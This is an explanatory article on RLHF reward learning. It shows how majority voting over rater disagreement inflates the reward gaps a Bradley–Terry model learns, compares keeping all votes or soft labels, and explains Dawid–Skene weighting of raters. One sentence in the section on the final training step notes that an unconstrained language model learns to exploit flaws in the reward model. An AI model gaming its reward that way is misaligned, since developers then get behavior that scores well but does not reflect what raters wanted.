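# What reward learning loses when rater disagreement is settled by majority vote

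## How do human comparisons train a reward model, and why do raters disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF mainly for tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a poem, rather than for arithmetic or code, which a program can grade or test. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers "reach for when there is no right answer".

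Two people who compare the same pair of responses often prefer different ones. Developers who can afford it therefore show each pair to several raters, usually three to five, and many keep only the majority label. A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote then produce the same label. Developers can instead use statistical models, such as those that estimate each rater's accuracy or place responses on a continuous scale, or they can keep every vote. Which approach makes sense depends on what a dissenting vote means.

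### From a choice to a score

A comparison is one rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are collected because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. When one person ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 comparisons.

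To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number, the reward, for a prompt and response together. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to votes. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

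The reward gap, r(A) − r(B), represents preference strength. At a gap of 0, a rater is equally likely to pick A or B. At a gap of 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

For each vote, the training program computes the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses and assigns a loss of −log σ(gap). Suppose the model currently scores A above B by 1. The loss is then 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which widens A's lead after a vote for A and narrows it after a vote for B. The change is larger when the model had given the vote a lower probability. These changes cancel out when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the votes. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), almost exactly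 1. So when raters only name a winner, the dissenting votes on a pair are the direct evidence of how strong the preference is.

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted vote, so pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also has no term for the rater. It treats all 100 people as if they shared one pair of scores and differed only by chance, so the 27 votes for B count as random variation even if all 27 people would choose B again.

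In the last step, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization, makes high-scoring responses more probable. If this optimization is unconstrained, the language model will learn to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, and rescales. With τ at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 in favor of response A multiplies its odds over response B by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. An error in the size of the gap therefore changes the language model's behavior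 even when the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

Raters may be several steps removed from the model that their votes help train. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent recipe for this stage of training, runs reinforcement learning against an openly available reward model and collects no new human labels. It uses prompts from an older Anthropic dataset but does not train on the human choices in that dataset. A decision about how to combine votes, made once when someone publishes a dataset or a reward model, can therefore affect systems whose developers had no contact with the raters.

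### How many votes per pair

For years, each comparison usually received only one label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, reports that its team usually collected a single label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. On a subset with enough shared comparisons, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues also had most comparisons labeled once, "for cost reasons", although their training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. (The 73% in the worked example is unrelated.) At Anthropic, crowdworkers held live conversations with a model and chose which of two replies to continue with. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that their average agreement with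 the company's own researchers was about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. When a comparison has only one label, the data cannot show whether raters would have disagreed about it.

The chip maker NVIDIA took a different approach with its HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert counts among the best open examples of human preference data with a documented method. The original HelpSteer, from 2023, had only one rater per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three people rate each response on a five-point scale, and added two more when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41 raters per sample. The team then kept the three ratings closest to each other. In an example from their conference slides, they kept three zeros from ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, where a plain mean would have given 0.8. If even the closest three differed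 by more than 2 points, as with 1, 2 and 4, they dropped the sample. That removed about 10% of samples. Across all stages of filtering, the vendor and the researchers threw out roughly half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, and reached 0.791 after they dropped the contested samples. The last rise was nearly automatic, because removing samples on which raters disagree raises the measured agreement. They acknowledged that some of what they removed might reflect individual preference rather than misunderstanding of the task.

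A companion release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), asked raters to compare the same responses directly. Raters had six graded choices, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and could reject both responses but not call a tie. The label is the rounded mean of the three most similar votes, which is close to a majority vote but can differ from it. If two raters find response 1 slightly better and one finds response 2 slightly better, a majority vote picks response 1. The mean favors response 1 by a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair drops out of training. Pairs with a zero label made up 22% of the samples. Agreement on these preferences, measured by kappa, rose from 0.489 in the raw votes to 0.878 after all the filtering.

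The next release, covering 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters, kept the same procedure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. The procedure removes the pair in both cases, even though the two explanations are very different.

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, has 10,461 pairs with four votes each. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to study preference strength, describes the four raters as two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Raters could declare a tie, and did so in about 26% of the votes. The official label is the majority vote. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces raters' answers to one chosen and one rejected response for the Bradley–Terry loss,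 whatever scale the raters used, so most of the detail is lost before training.

### What a 2–1 vote can mean

When one of three raters dissents on a pair, the simplest explanation is that all three share a weak preference, and any of them might have chosen differently on another day. Such splits are common even among careful raters with the same taste. At a reward gap of 1, three independent raters split 59% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that such variation can be worth training on, because a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

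The dissenter may instead belong to a rater subgroup, a set of people whose preferences consistently differ from the others'. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Expertise does not remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had specialists judge AI responses in mental-health safety testing and traced their disagreement to different professional frameworks. The Bradley–Terry reading fails in such cases because the dissenter would vote the same way again.

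Raters can also disagree persistently because they interpret the question differently, rather than because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater will answer consistently, so asking them the same question again will not expose the problem. Clearer instructions would fix this, whereas a real difference in values might justify a model that adapts to its user.

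A dissenter may also have made a mistake. Raters click the wrong button, skim, or miss a false statement. Such votes are label noise because they do not express the rater's considered preference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* offers a hint of how common they may be. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that rise presumably came from colleagues pointing out oversights, but discussion also makes people conform, so not all of it is corrected error. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters have no view and answer because the form requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and have documented them since the 1960s.

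In the remaining case, the rater thinks both responses are good, but a forced choice still makes one the winner and the other the loser. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysian participants judged separately whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants assigned to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses each had approval from two or more participants. In one of the paper's examples, the date of Malaysia's independence can sensibly be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia took its present form with Sabah and Sarawak. Keeping only the most approved response hides much of this approval. Responses in the third position won outright on 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73.

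The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% therefore shows that people readily accept more than one response, but it does not by itself show that separate cultural perspectives lie behind their choices. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. Results may also differ for ordinary requests, such as a recipe or a summary, because the prompts were deliberately value-laden and the researchers aimed for one response that agreed, one that disagreed and one that took a balanced line.

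### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out which of these causes dominates. The team obtained and released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These included votes on samples dropped from the original HelpSteer2 release, which brought that dataset back up to about 12,000 pairs. (*Diverging Preferences* reports 189 MultiPref raters, while *ResponseRank* reports 227.) MultiPref raters had marked each preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the team took the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores and treated 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

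A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference. By that rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because every MultiPref pair had four raters while most HelpSteer2 pairs had three, and disagreement is more likely with more raters. Under a stricter rule that requires significant preferences in both directions, the order reverses, with 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverging.

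Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's published agreement is much higher, at 0.791. Part of the gap arises because the published figure measures agreement on ratings of single responses, while the lower one measures agreement on differences between two ratings, which combine the noise in both. The rest comes from restoring the votes that the filters had removed.

Zhang and colleagues then read diverging pairs by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

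| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
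| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and sensible people could prefer either. Raters can also disagree because a prompt is unclear. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself in the first person and another printed a command prompt, and both interpretations were defensible. The large differences between the columns for refusals probably come more from the prompts than from the raters, since MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection built around harmful requests.

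The team concluded from this coding that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear prompts, with more than 75% of cases influenced by factors such as length, complexity and underspecification. This finding conflicts with the assumption behind a single majority label, and the team later tested reward models and automated judges on pairs where raters disagreed. But the hand-coded samples were small. The team developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of its members then coded 50 new pairs from each to check that they agreed. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when all the causes given to a pair had to match exactly. A share of 24% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 33% on 100 pairs, and 14% to 37% on 50 pairs.

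The bottom row covers disagreements over errors in the responses, such as an invented fact, so it also doesn't measure the rate of rater mistakes. Raters split when one of them misses the error or minds it less, and only a missed error is label noise. The taxonomy has no category for careless clicks, and the coders had no easy way to identify them. Nearly any two responses differ in length or layout, so a coder looking for a reasonable explanation of a split vote will usually find one, whether or not the rater had it in mind.

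Weak preferences are just as hard to find in these numbers, because the definition of a diverging pair excludes every split in which all the raters had only slight preferences or none. Chance variation around a shared, mild preference is most likely in those pairs. The study gives good reason to think that many strong disagreements have intelligible reasons, but it doesn't show how many of all split votes come from lasting differences. When each rater votes only once, a slip, a passing mood and a settled taste look the same, and telling them apart requires repeated judgments from the same people.

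## What does a majority vote keep, and what does it discard?

Majority vote is a sensible way to correct dissenting votes that are mistakes. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that every voter picks it with the same probability above 1/2, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority of an odd-sized group is then right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

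### The case for voting

If three raters each identify the better response 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a panel of five reaches 94.2%. Adding two raters to a panel of three can change the result only if the vote was 2–1 and both new raters side with the minority. The larger panel is more accurate because these changes correct a wrong result four times as often as they overturn a right one.

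Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Raters who never speak to each other still read the same instructions and the same two responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such common causes tend to make people err together. Suppose that 80% of pairs are straightforward, and each rater gets 90% of those right. The other 20% contain a confident falsehood that fools most people, so each rater gets only 40% of those right. Each rater is then right on 80% of all pairs. A panel of three is right on 85%, compared with 90% if their errors were independent, and a panel of five is right on 86%. A very large panel gets every straightforward pair right and every misleading pair wrong, so its accuracy falls back to 80%.

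Applying the theorem separately to each kind of pair doesn't make its assumptions hold. Errors within one kind are closer to independent, but raters must then be better than chance on every kind, and they aren't on the misleading one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

The theorem also assumes that each comparison has a correct answer. Some do, for example when one response gets a date wrong. A choice between a long and a short answer about gift jewelry probably does not, and then "right more often" has no meaning. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem in social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. On that view, raters can disagree without any of them being wrong.

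### When no other rule finds the winner more often

Even when there is a correct answer, another rule might recover it more often than majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows when no other rule can do better. It compares majority vote with an ideal aggregator that knows the raters' error rates and how common each answer is, and picks the more probable answer given the votes. If all raters have the same error rate for both answers, and that rate is below 1/2, majority vote matches the ideal aggregator on every item exactly when the share of items where the rarer answer is correct exceeds the error rate.

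An example shows where the condition comes from. Suppose raters err 30% of the time and answer B is correct for 80% of items. In a 2–1 vote for A, two opposing votes cancel and the remaining one multiplies A's odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The odds started at 4 to 1 for B, so B is still more likely, and the ideal aggregator picks B, the dissenter's answer. When Purificato and colleagues simulated this case with three raters, majority voting was right on 78.6% of items and the ideal aggregator on 84.1%, while always answering B would have been right on about 80%.

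Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem. If developers show the two responses in random order, the better response is equally likely to be in either position, so the condition holds for any shared error rate below 1/2. The condition can fail if the developer knows something else about the responses, such as which one came from a much stronger model.

The assumption that raters are equally reliable matters more. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) lists it, along with independence, as an assumption of plain majority voting. On one real two-class dataset with five raters per item, Purificato and colleagues found that plain voting recovered 88.7% of the reference labels, and that weighting votes by each rater's estimated accuracy recovered 90.4%. Their "ideal" aggregator scored lower than the weighted vote, at 89.1%, because they had given it one average error rate for all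 raters. The Dawid–Skene model, the standard method for estimating each rater's errors, scored 50.2%, which is chance level on this balanced dataset and looks more like a failed run than a property of the model. On another dataset, with 20 raters per item, plain and weighted voting both scored 94.2%.

So voting is a good way to find the winner when there is one and the raters are about equally careful. These results don't cover how strongly people prefer the winner.

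### How voting inflates preference strength

Let p be the share of a population of raters who prefer response A to response B, and draw three of them at random. All three choose A with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority label is therefore A with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If each rater independently picks A with probability 0.60, the majority of a panel of three picks A with probability 0.648, and the majority of a panel of five with probability 0.683. In the jury theorem, where 0.60 is each rater's chance of choosing the correct answer, the rise from 0.60 to 0.648 is a gain in accuracy. But if 60% of people really do prefer A, 0.648 overstates the share who do.

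If 60% of raters prefer one response, a majority of three raters will prefer it with probability 0.648. Each pair has only one majority label, so the reward model learns this frequency from many pairs it treats as similar. The true gap in reward is the log-odds of the 60% share, log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels from three raters learns a gap of 0.61. With five raters it learns a gap of 0.77, so adding raters to the vote makes the estimate of preference strength worse.

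The calculation is the same whether or not the 40% who pick B are the same people from pair to pair, as long as each pair gets a new random panel of raters.

Near an even split, the inflation factor is the slope of the majority-vote curve at p = 1/2. For three raters, the curve 3p² − 2p³ has slope 6p(1 − p), which equals 1.5 at that point. A share slightly above one half therefore ends up about 1.5 times as far from one half, and the log-odds stretch by the same factor. For five raters, the slope is 30p²(1 − p)², which gives 1.875. The factor also equals the number of raters multiplied by the chance that a given rater casts the deciding vote, which happens when the others split evenly. With three raters, the other two split evenly half the time, and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With five, the other four split evenly with probability 6/16, and 5 × 6/16 = 1.875. Seven raters give 2.19, and for a large panel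 of m raters the factor is about 0.8√m.

Majority voting multiplies the log-odds in favor of A by a larger factor when raters prefer A more strongly. B wins a panel of three only if at least two raters choose it, so when few raters prefer B, its chance of winning is roughly proportional to the square of its share of the vote. As that share shrinks, the factor approaches 2 for three raters and 3 for five.

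| True gap | Share preferring A | Fitted gap, 3 raters | Fitted gap, 5 raters | Information kept, 3 raters | Information kept, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 73% | 66% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.53 | 1.95 | 62% | 49% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.20 | 4.25 | 37% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 5.02 | 6.91 | 17% | 3% |

The last two columns compare the Fisher information in a majority label with that in the full set of votes. Fisher information measures how precisely the true gap can be estimated from the data. A majority label keeps most of this information for close pairs but very little for lopsided ones, because a panel of five picks A 99.9% of the time at a gap of 3 and at almost the same rate at a gap of 4. At a gap of 3, one randomly chosen vote carries nearly six times as much information about the gap as the majority label of five people.

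In the last step of training, with the penalty weight τ at 0.5, a true gap of 0.41 should multiply the language model's odds of A over B by 2.25. The fitted gaps multiply them by 3.4 with three raters and by 4.6 with five. A developer who knew the gaps were inflated could offset much of the inflation by raising τ in proportion, and one who tunes τ by trial and error may do so unknowingly. But the inflation varies with the strength of the preference, so no single τ corrects it exactly. A single τ also can't correct a dataset that mixes panel sizes, because the same true preference produces different gaps depending on how many people voted.

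All this applies to a reward model that fits label frequencies well. Zhang and colleagues checked real reward models by comparing the reward gaps they predict after training on either all votes or only the majority labels.

### Keeping one vote, or all of them

Keeping only one of the three votes, chosen at random, avoids the inflation. That vote is for A with probability p, so across many similar pairs A still wins 60% of the time. Early datasets with one label per comparison did this by default, so they preserved preference strength better than a majority vote does.

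The drawback is a noisier label on each pair, although a three-rater vote reduces the noise only slightly for close pairs. When 60% of raters prefer A, two independent raters disagree 48% of the time, and the majority votes of two independent panels of three disagree 46% of the time. *STABLEVAL* (2026) attributes this instability to the hard threshold in a majority vote, because removing a single rater can change a label decided by one vote.

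Keeping all three votes preserves p and discards nothing. Suppose the panel splits 2–1 for A. The average loss over the three votes is

2/3 × (−log σ(gap)) + 1/3 × (−log σ(−gap)),

where gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This is the loss for a soft label of 2/3, so for a model that ignores who cast each vote, training on separate votes and training on the vote share are the same thing. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) accordingly defines a soft label as an estimate of the true Bradley–Terry probability, which developers can obtain from a panel's votes or from an AI system's scores.

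The vote share from a small panel is a rough estimate of how raters in general would split. Three votes can only produce a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and if each rater has a 60% chance of preferring one response, the panel is unanimous 28% of the time. These errors average out over many similar pairs, but a model flexible enough to memorize individual pairs will learn the errors. *ResponseRank* tested rater agreement as a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss and warns that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively.

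### What theory predicts about fitting all votes

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026; first posted in 2022) compares the two approaches in general. In its model, each example has a list of numerical features x, and each of m labelers votes yes with probability σ(θ·x), where θ is a list of weights. If x is the difference between the features of two responses, this is a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. The direction of θ then determines which response the model ranks higher, and its length determines how large the reward gaps are.

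They fit the same logistic regression twice, once to all the votes and once to the majority labels. As the number of examples grows, the fit to all the votes recovers both the direction and the length, while the fit to majority labels recovers the direction but gives a length that is too large by a factor that grows like √m. This is the inflation derived above, but for a model that learns from features instead of treating each pair separately.

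Majority labels also give a less precise estimate of the direction. With m labelers per example, the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all votes, but only to 1/√m with majority labels. Going from 4 labelers to 16 cuts the variance to roughly a quarter with all votes and roughly half with majority labels; these figures are approximate because the rates hold for large m. Majority labels do worse because they are uncertain only for examples near an even split, and examples with near-certain labels provide little information about the direction. As m grows, the band of uncertain examples narrows in proportion to 1/√m.

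The size of this loss depends on how close the comparisons are. If most are near an even split, majority labels are almost as efficient as the full votes. If most are easy, voting removes nearly all the dissent, and a linear boundary may separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite best fit, because scaling up the weights keeps lowering the training loss.

A better fitting method cannot fully recover what the majority vote discards. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method using only majority labels can improve on the 1/√m rate for the direction. They also show that different combinations of true length, panel size and voting curve can produce identical majority labels. A researcher who knows that every panel had three raters and assumes the logistic curve can remove the inflation in length by fitting 3p² − 2p³ in place of p, but this correction isn't possible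 if the dataset gives only the winners and not the panel sizes.

Majority labels have an advantage when the logistic curve is wrong. Suppose raters click at random 10% of the time. Even for an overwhelming preference, the vote share then levels off at 95%, while the logistic curve continues toward 100%. Fitting a model to all the votes then leaves an error in the estimated direction that extra labelers do not reduce. Majority labels depend mainly on which side of 50% the vote share falls, which is the same for both curves, so the variance with majority labels keeps shrinking at the 1/√m rate. Both methods still find the right direction with enough examples, but each additional labeler helps more with majority labels. If the developer can estimate the curve, or each labeler's reliability, fitting all the votes regains the faster rate.

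These theorems assume that all labelers share the same θ, meaning that they care about the same qualities in the same proportions, though some may be more erratic than others. If one subgroup of raters likes detail and another likes brevity, there is no single direction to recover. The robustness result gives no reason to prefer majority labels here, because it protects against a wrong curve and not against a divided population.

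### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on images. Their smallest dataset has 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, each photograph labeled by 39 crowdworkers. They reduced each photograph to 25 features, fitted both models with 1 to 35 labelers, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Both models classified better with more labelers, but the one trained on all votes was more accurate and better calibrated. They measured accuracy as agreement with the labelers' own votes, so the more accurate model is better at predicting how people label the photographs but may not be better at identifying the birds.

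The next test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images in ten classes with about 50 human labels each. Labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two methods hardly differed on the full set. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of labelers agreed, the model trained on all votes again did better. Their final experiment simulated labelers for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, the source of CIFAR-10H. Fitting all votes beat every method that first combined them, and among those methods, soft labels beat hard ones. The simulated labelers followed exactly the curve the model assumed, so this experiment could not have shown the advantage of majority labels.

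Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They assume that every item has a true label and compare training on separate noisy labels with combining them first. Voting reduces noise but leaves fewer labels. With three raters who each err 20% of the time, it cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If they each err 40% of the time, it cuts the rate only to 35.2%, a small improvement for discarding two of every three labels. Their bounds on worst-case error accordingly favor separate labels when raters are noisy or few, and combined labels when raters are accurate or numerous.

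The experiments fit this pattern loosely. On two small two-class datasets, Breast and German, combining labels tended to work better than keeping them separate, even in some cases where the theory favors separate labels. With three simulated raters, 40% noise and a standard loss, accuracy on Breast was 96.1% for majority labels and 92.1% for separate ones. On German, separate labels did better, with 68.3% against 65.8%. The Breast scores differ by multiples of 0.44 points, which implies a test set of about 228 examples, so the four-point difference comes from nine of them.

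CIFAR-10N is another relabeled version of CIFAR-10, with three labels for each training image. Training on human labels with the same standard loss gave the following accuracies.

| Dataset | Noise in single labels | Labels per image | Majority labels | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | about 18% | 3 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 7–9% | 5 | 80.7% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10H | 7–9% | 49 | 81.7% | 80.8% |

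Wei and colleagues found no evidence of a difference on CIFAR-10N (p = 0.71), though they conclude that separate labels are better there. The advantage of majority labels on CIFAR-10H is better supported, with p-values of 0.03 for smaller panels and below 0.001 for larger ones.

The two teams therefore disagree about CIFAR-10H, largely because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues trained deep networks on all the images and counted how often they matched a single true label. Cheng and colleagues fitted linear models to the contested images and measured how well they predicted the labelers' votes. When a picture shows a cat, a vote for "dog" is an error, and removing it helps. When raters compare two acceptable answers, predicting their votes is closer to a reward model's purpose.

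Preference data probably resembles CIFAR-10N more than CIFAR-10H. If every comparison had a right answer and all labelers were equally accurate, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would imply an error rate of about 16%, close to CIFAR-10N's 18%. With three raters at that level of noise, Wei and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two methods. But accuracy does not measure whether preference strength is inflated, because doubling every reward gap leaves the winners unchanged.

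## How do latent-class models weigh raters of unequal accuracy?

A careful rater's vote deserves more weight than a careless one's, but developers rarely know which raters are careful. They can test raters on response pairs with known answers, but few pairs for open-ended prompts have them. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from the votes alone. Their data came from five anesthetists who had graded the health of 45 surgical patients on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct grades.

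### A hidden answer and a table of errors

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes, which nobody observes. A comparison has two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the general model, which needs three assumptions here:

- The prior is the share of pairs in each class. If developers choose at random which response to call A, the prior is one half.
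- Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each vote for each true class.
- Votes are conditionally independent. Once the true class is fixed, one rater's vote carries no information about another's.

Bayes' rule then turns the votes on a pair into odds. The odds that A is better equal the prior odds multiplied, for each rater, by

P(this vote if A is better) / P(this vote if B is better).

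Suppose that a rater with 90% accuracy says A and two raters with 60% accuracy say B. The vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote for B divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The resulting odds are 4 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.80, while a majority vote picks B. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with 90%.

The same rule handles several kinds of bad rater. A vote from a rater who clicks at random multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no effect. A rater who misread the instructions and keeps marking the worse response as better has an accuracy below one half, so the model counts each of that rater's votes as evidence for the other response.

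An error table can also describe a habit. This one belongs to an imaginary rater who tends to pick whichever response appears first:

| True class | Votes for the first response | Votes for the second response |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 95% | 5% |
| Second response is better | 45% | 55% |

When a rater habitually favors the first response, a vote for it multiplies its odds of being better by only 0.95/0.45, or about 2. A vote for the second response multiplies that response's odds by 0.55/0.05 = 11, because this rater rarely picks the second when the first is better. This works only if the classes refer to positions on the screen. If the order was random and the dataset records only which AI system won, the habit looks like ordinary carelessness.

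Pullin and colleagues found lopsided tables of this kind in data from five dentists who looked for cavities in X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones. The fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognizing healthy teeth.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The error tables would be easy to compute if the true classes were known, and the true classes would be easy to estimate if the tables were known. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

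1. Start with a guess at each pair's class, usually the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and compute each rater's error table from them. This is the maximization step.
3. Use the tables and Bayes' rule to compute a new probability for each pair's class. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. A pair with probability 0.8 for A now counts as 0.8 of an A pair and 0.2 of a B pair in every table.

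*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this algorithm to AI preference data, with ties as a third class. No round can lower the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed votes. But the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

Suppose the three raters from the example all vote on a very large number of pairs, and a simplified model gives each rater a single accuracy and keeps the prior at one half. The best rater matches the majority label on 82% of pairs and the other two on 76%, so the first round greatly overrates the weaker raters. When the best rater says A and the others say B, the first round gives A a probability of only 0.31. The next four rounds raise it to 0.41, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50, and the sixth takes it just past one half.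 It then rises slowly toward 0.80.

The algorithm is given no correct answers, so it estimates each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the others agree with each other on 52%. In the simplified model, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement for two raters equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are their accuracies. This difference is 0.16 between the best rater and each of the others, and 0.04 between the others. For the best rater, (2p − 1)² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which makes p equal to 0.9. But the six-point gap between 58% and 52% is hard to measure with 100 shared pairs, because each agreement rate then has a standard error of about five points.

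Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if raters make their mistakes independently. If two raters believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they will agree about it, and the model will raise its estimate of their accuracy. It will lower its estimate for raters who share an unusual taste, because it can only count their dissent as error.

### When weighting helps and when it backfires

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) compares the simplified model with majority voting in two constructed cases. In the first, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. With 100 experts among 10,000 raters who all label every item, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items, because chance imbalances among the guesses often outweigh the experts' votes. The Dawid–Skene model identifies the experts, and its error rate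 falls exponentially as the crowd grows.

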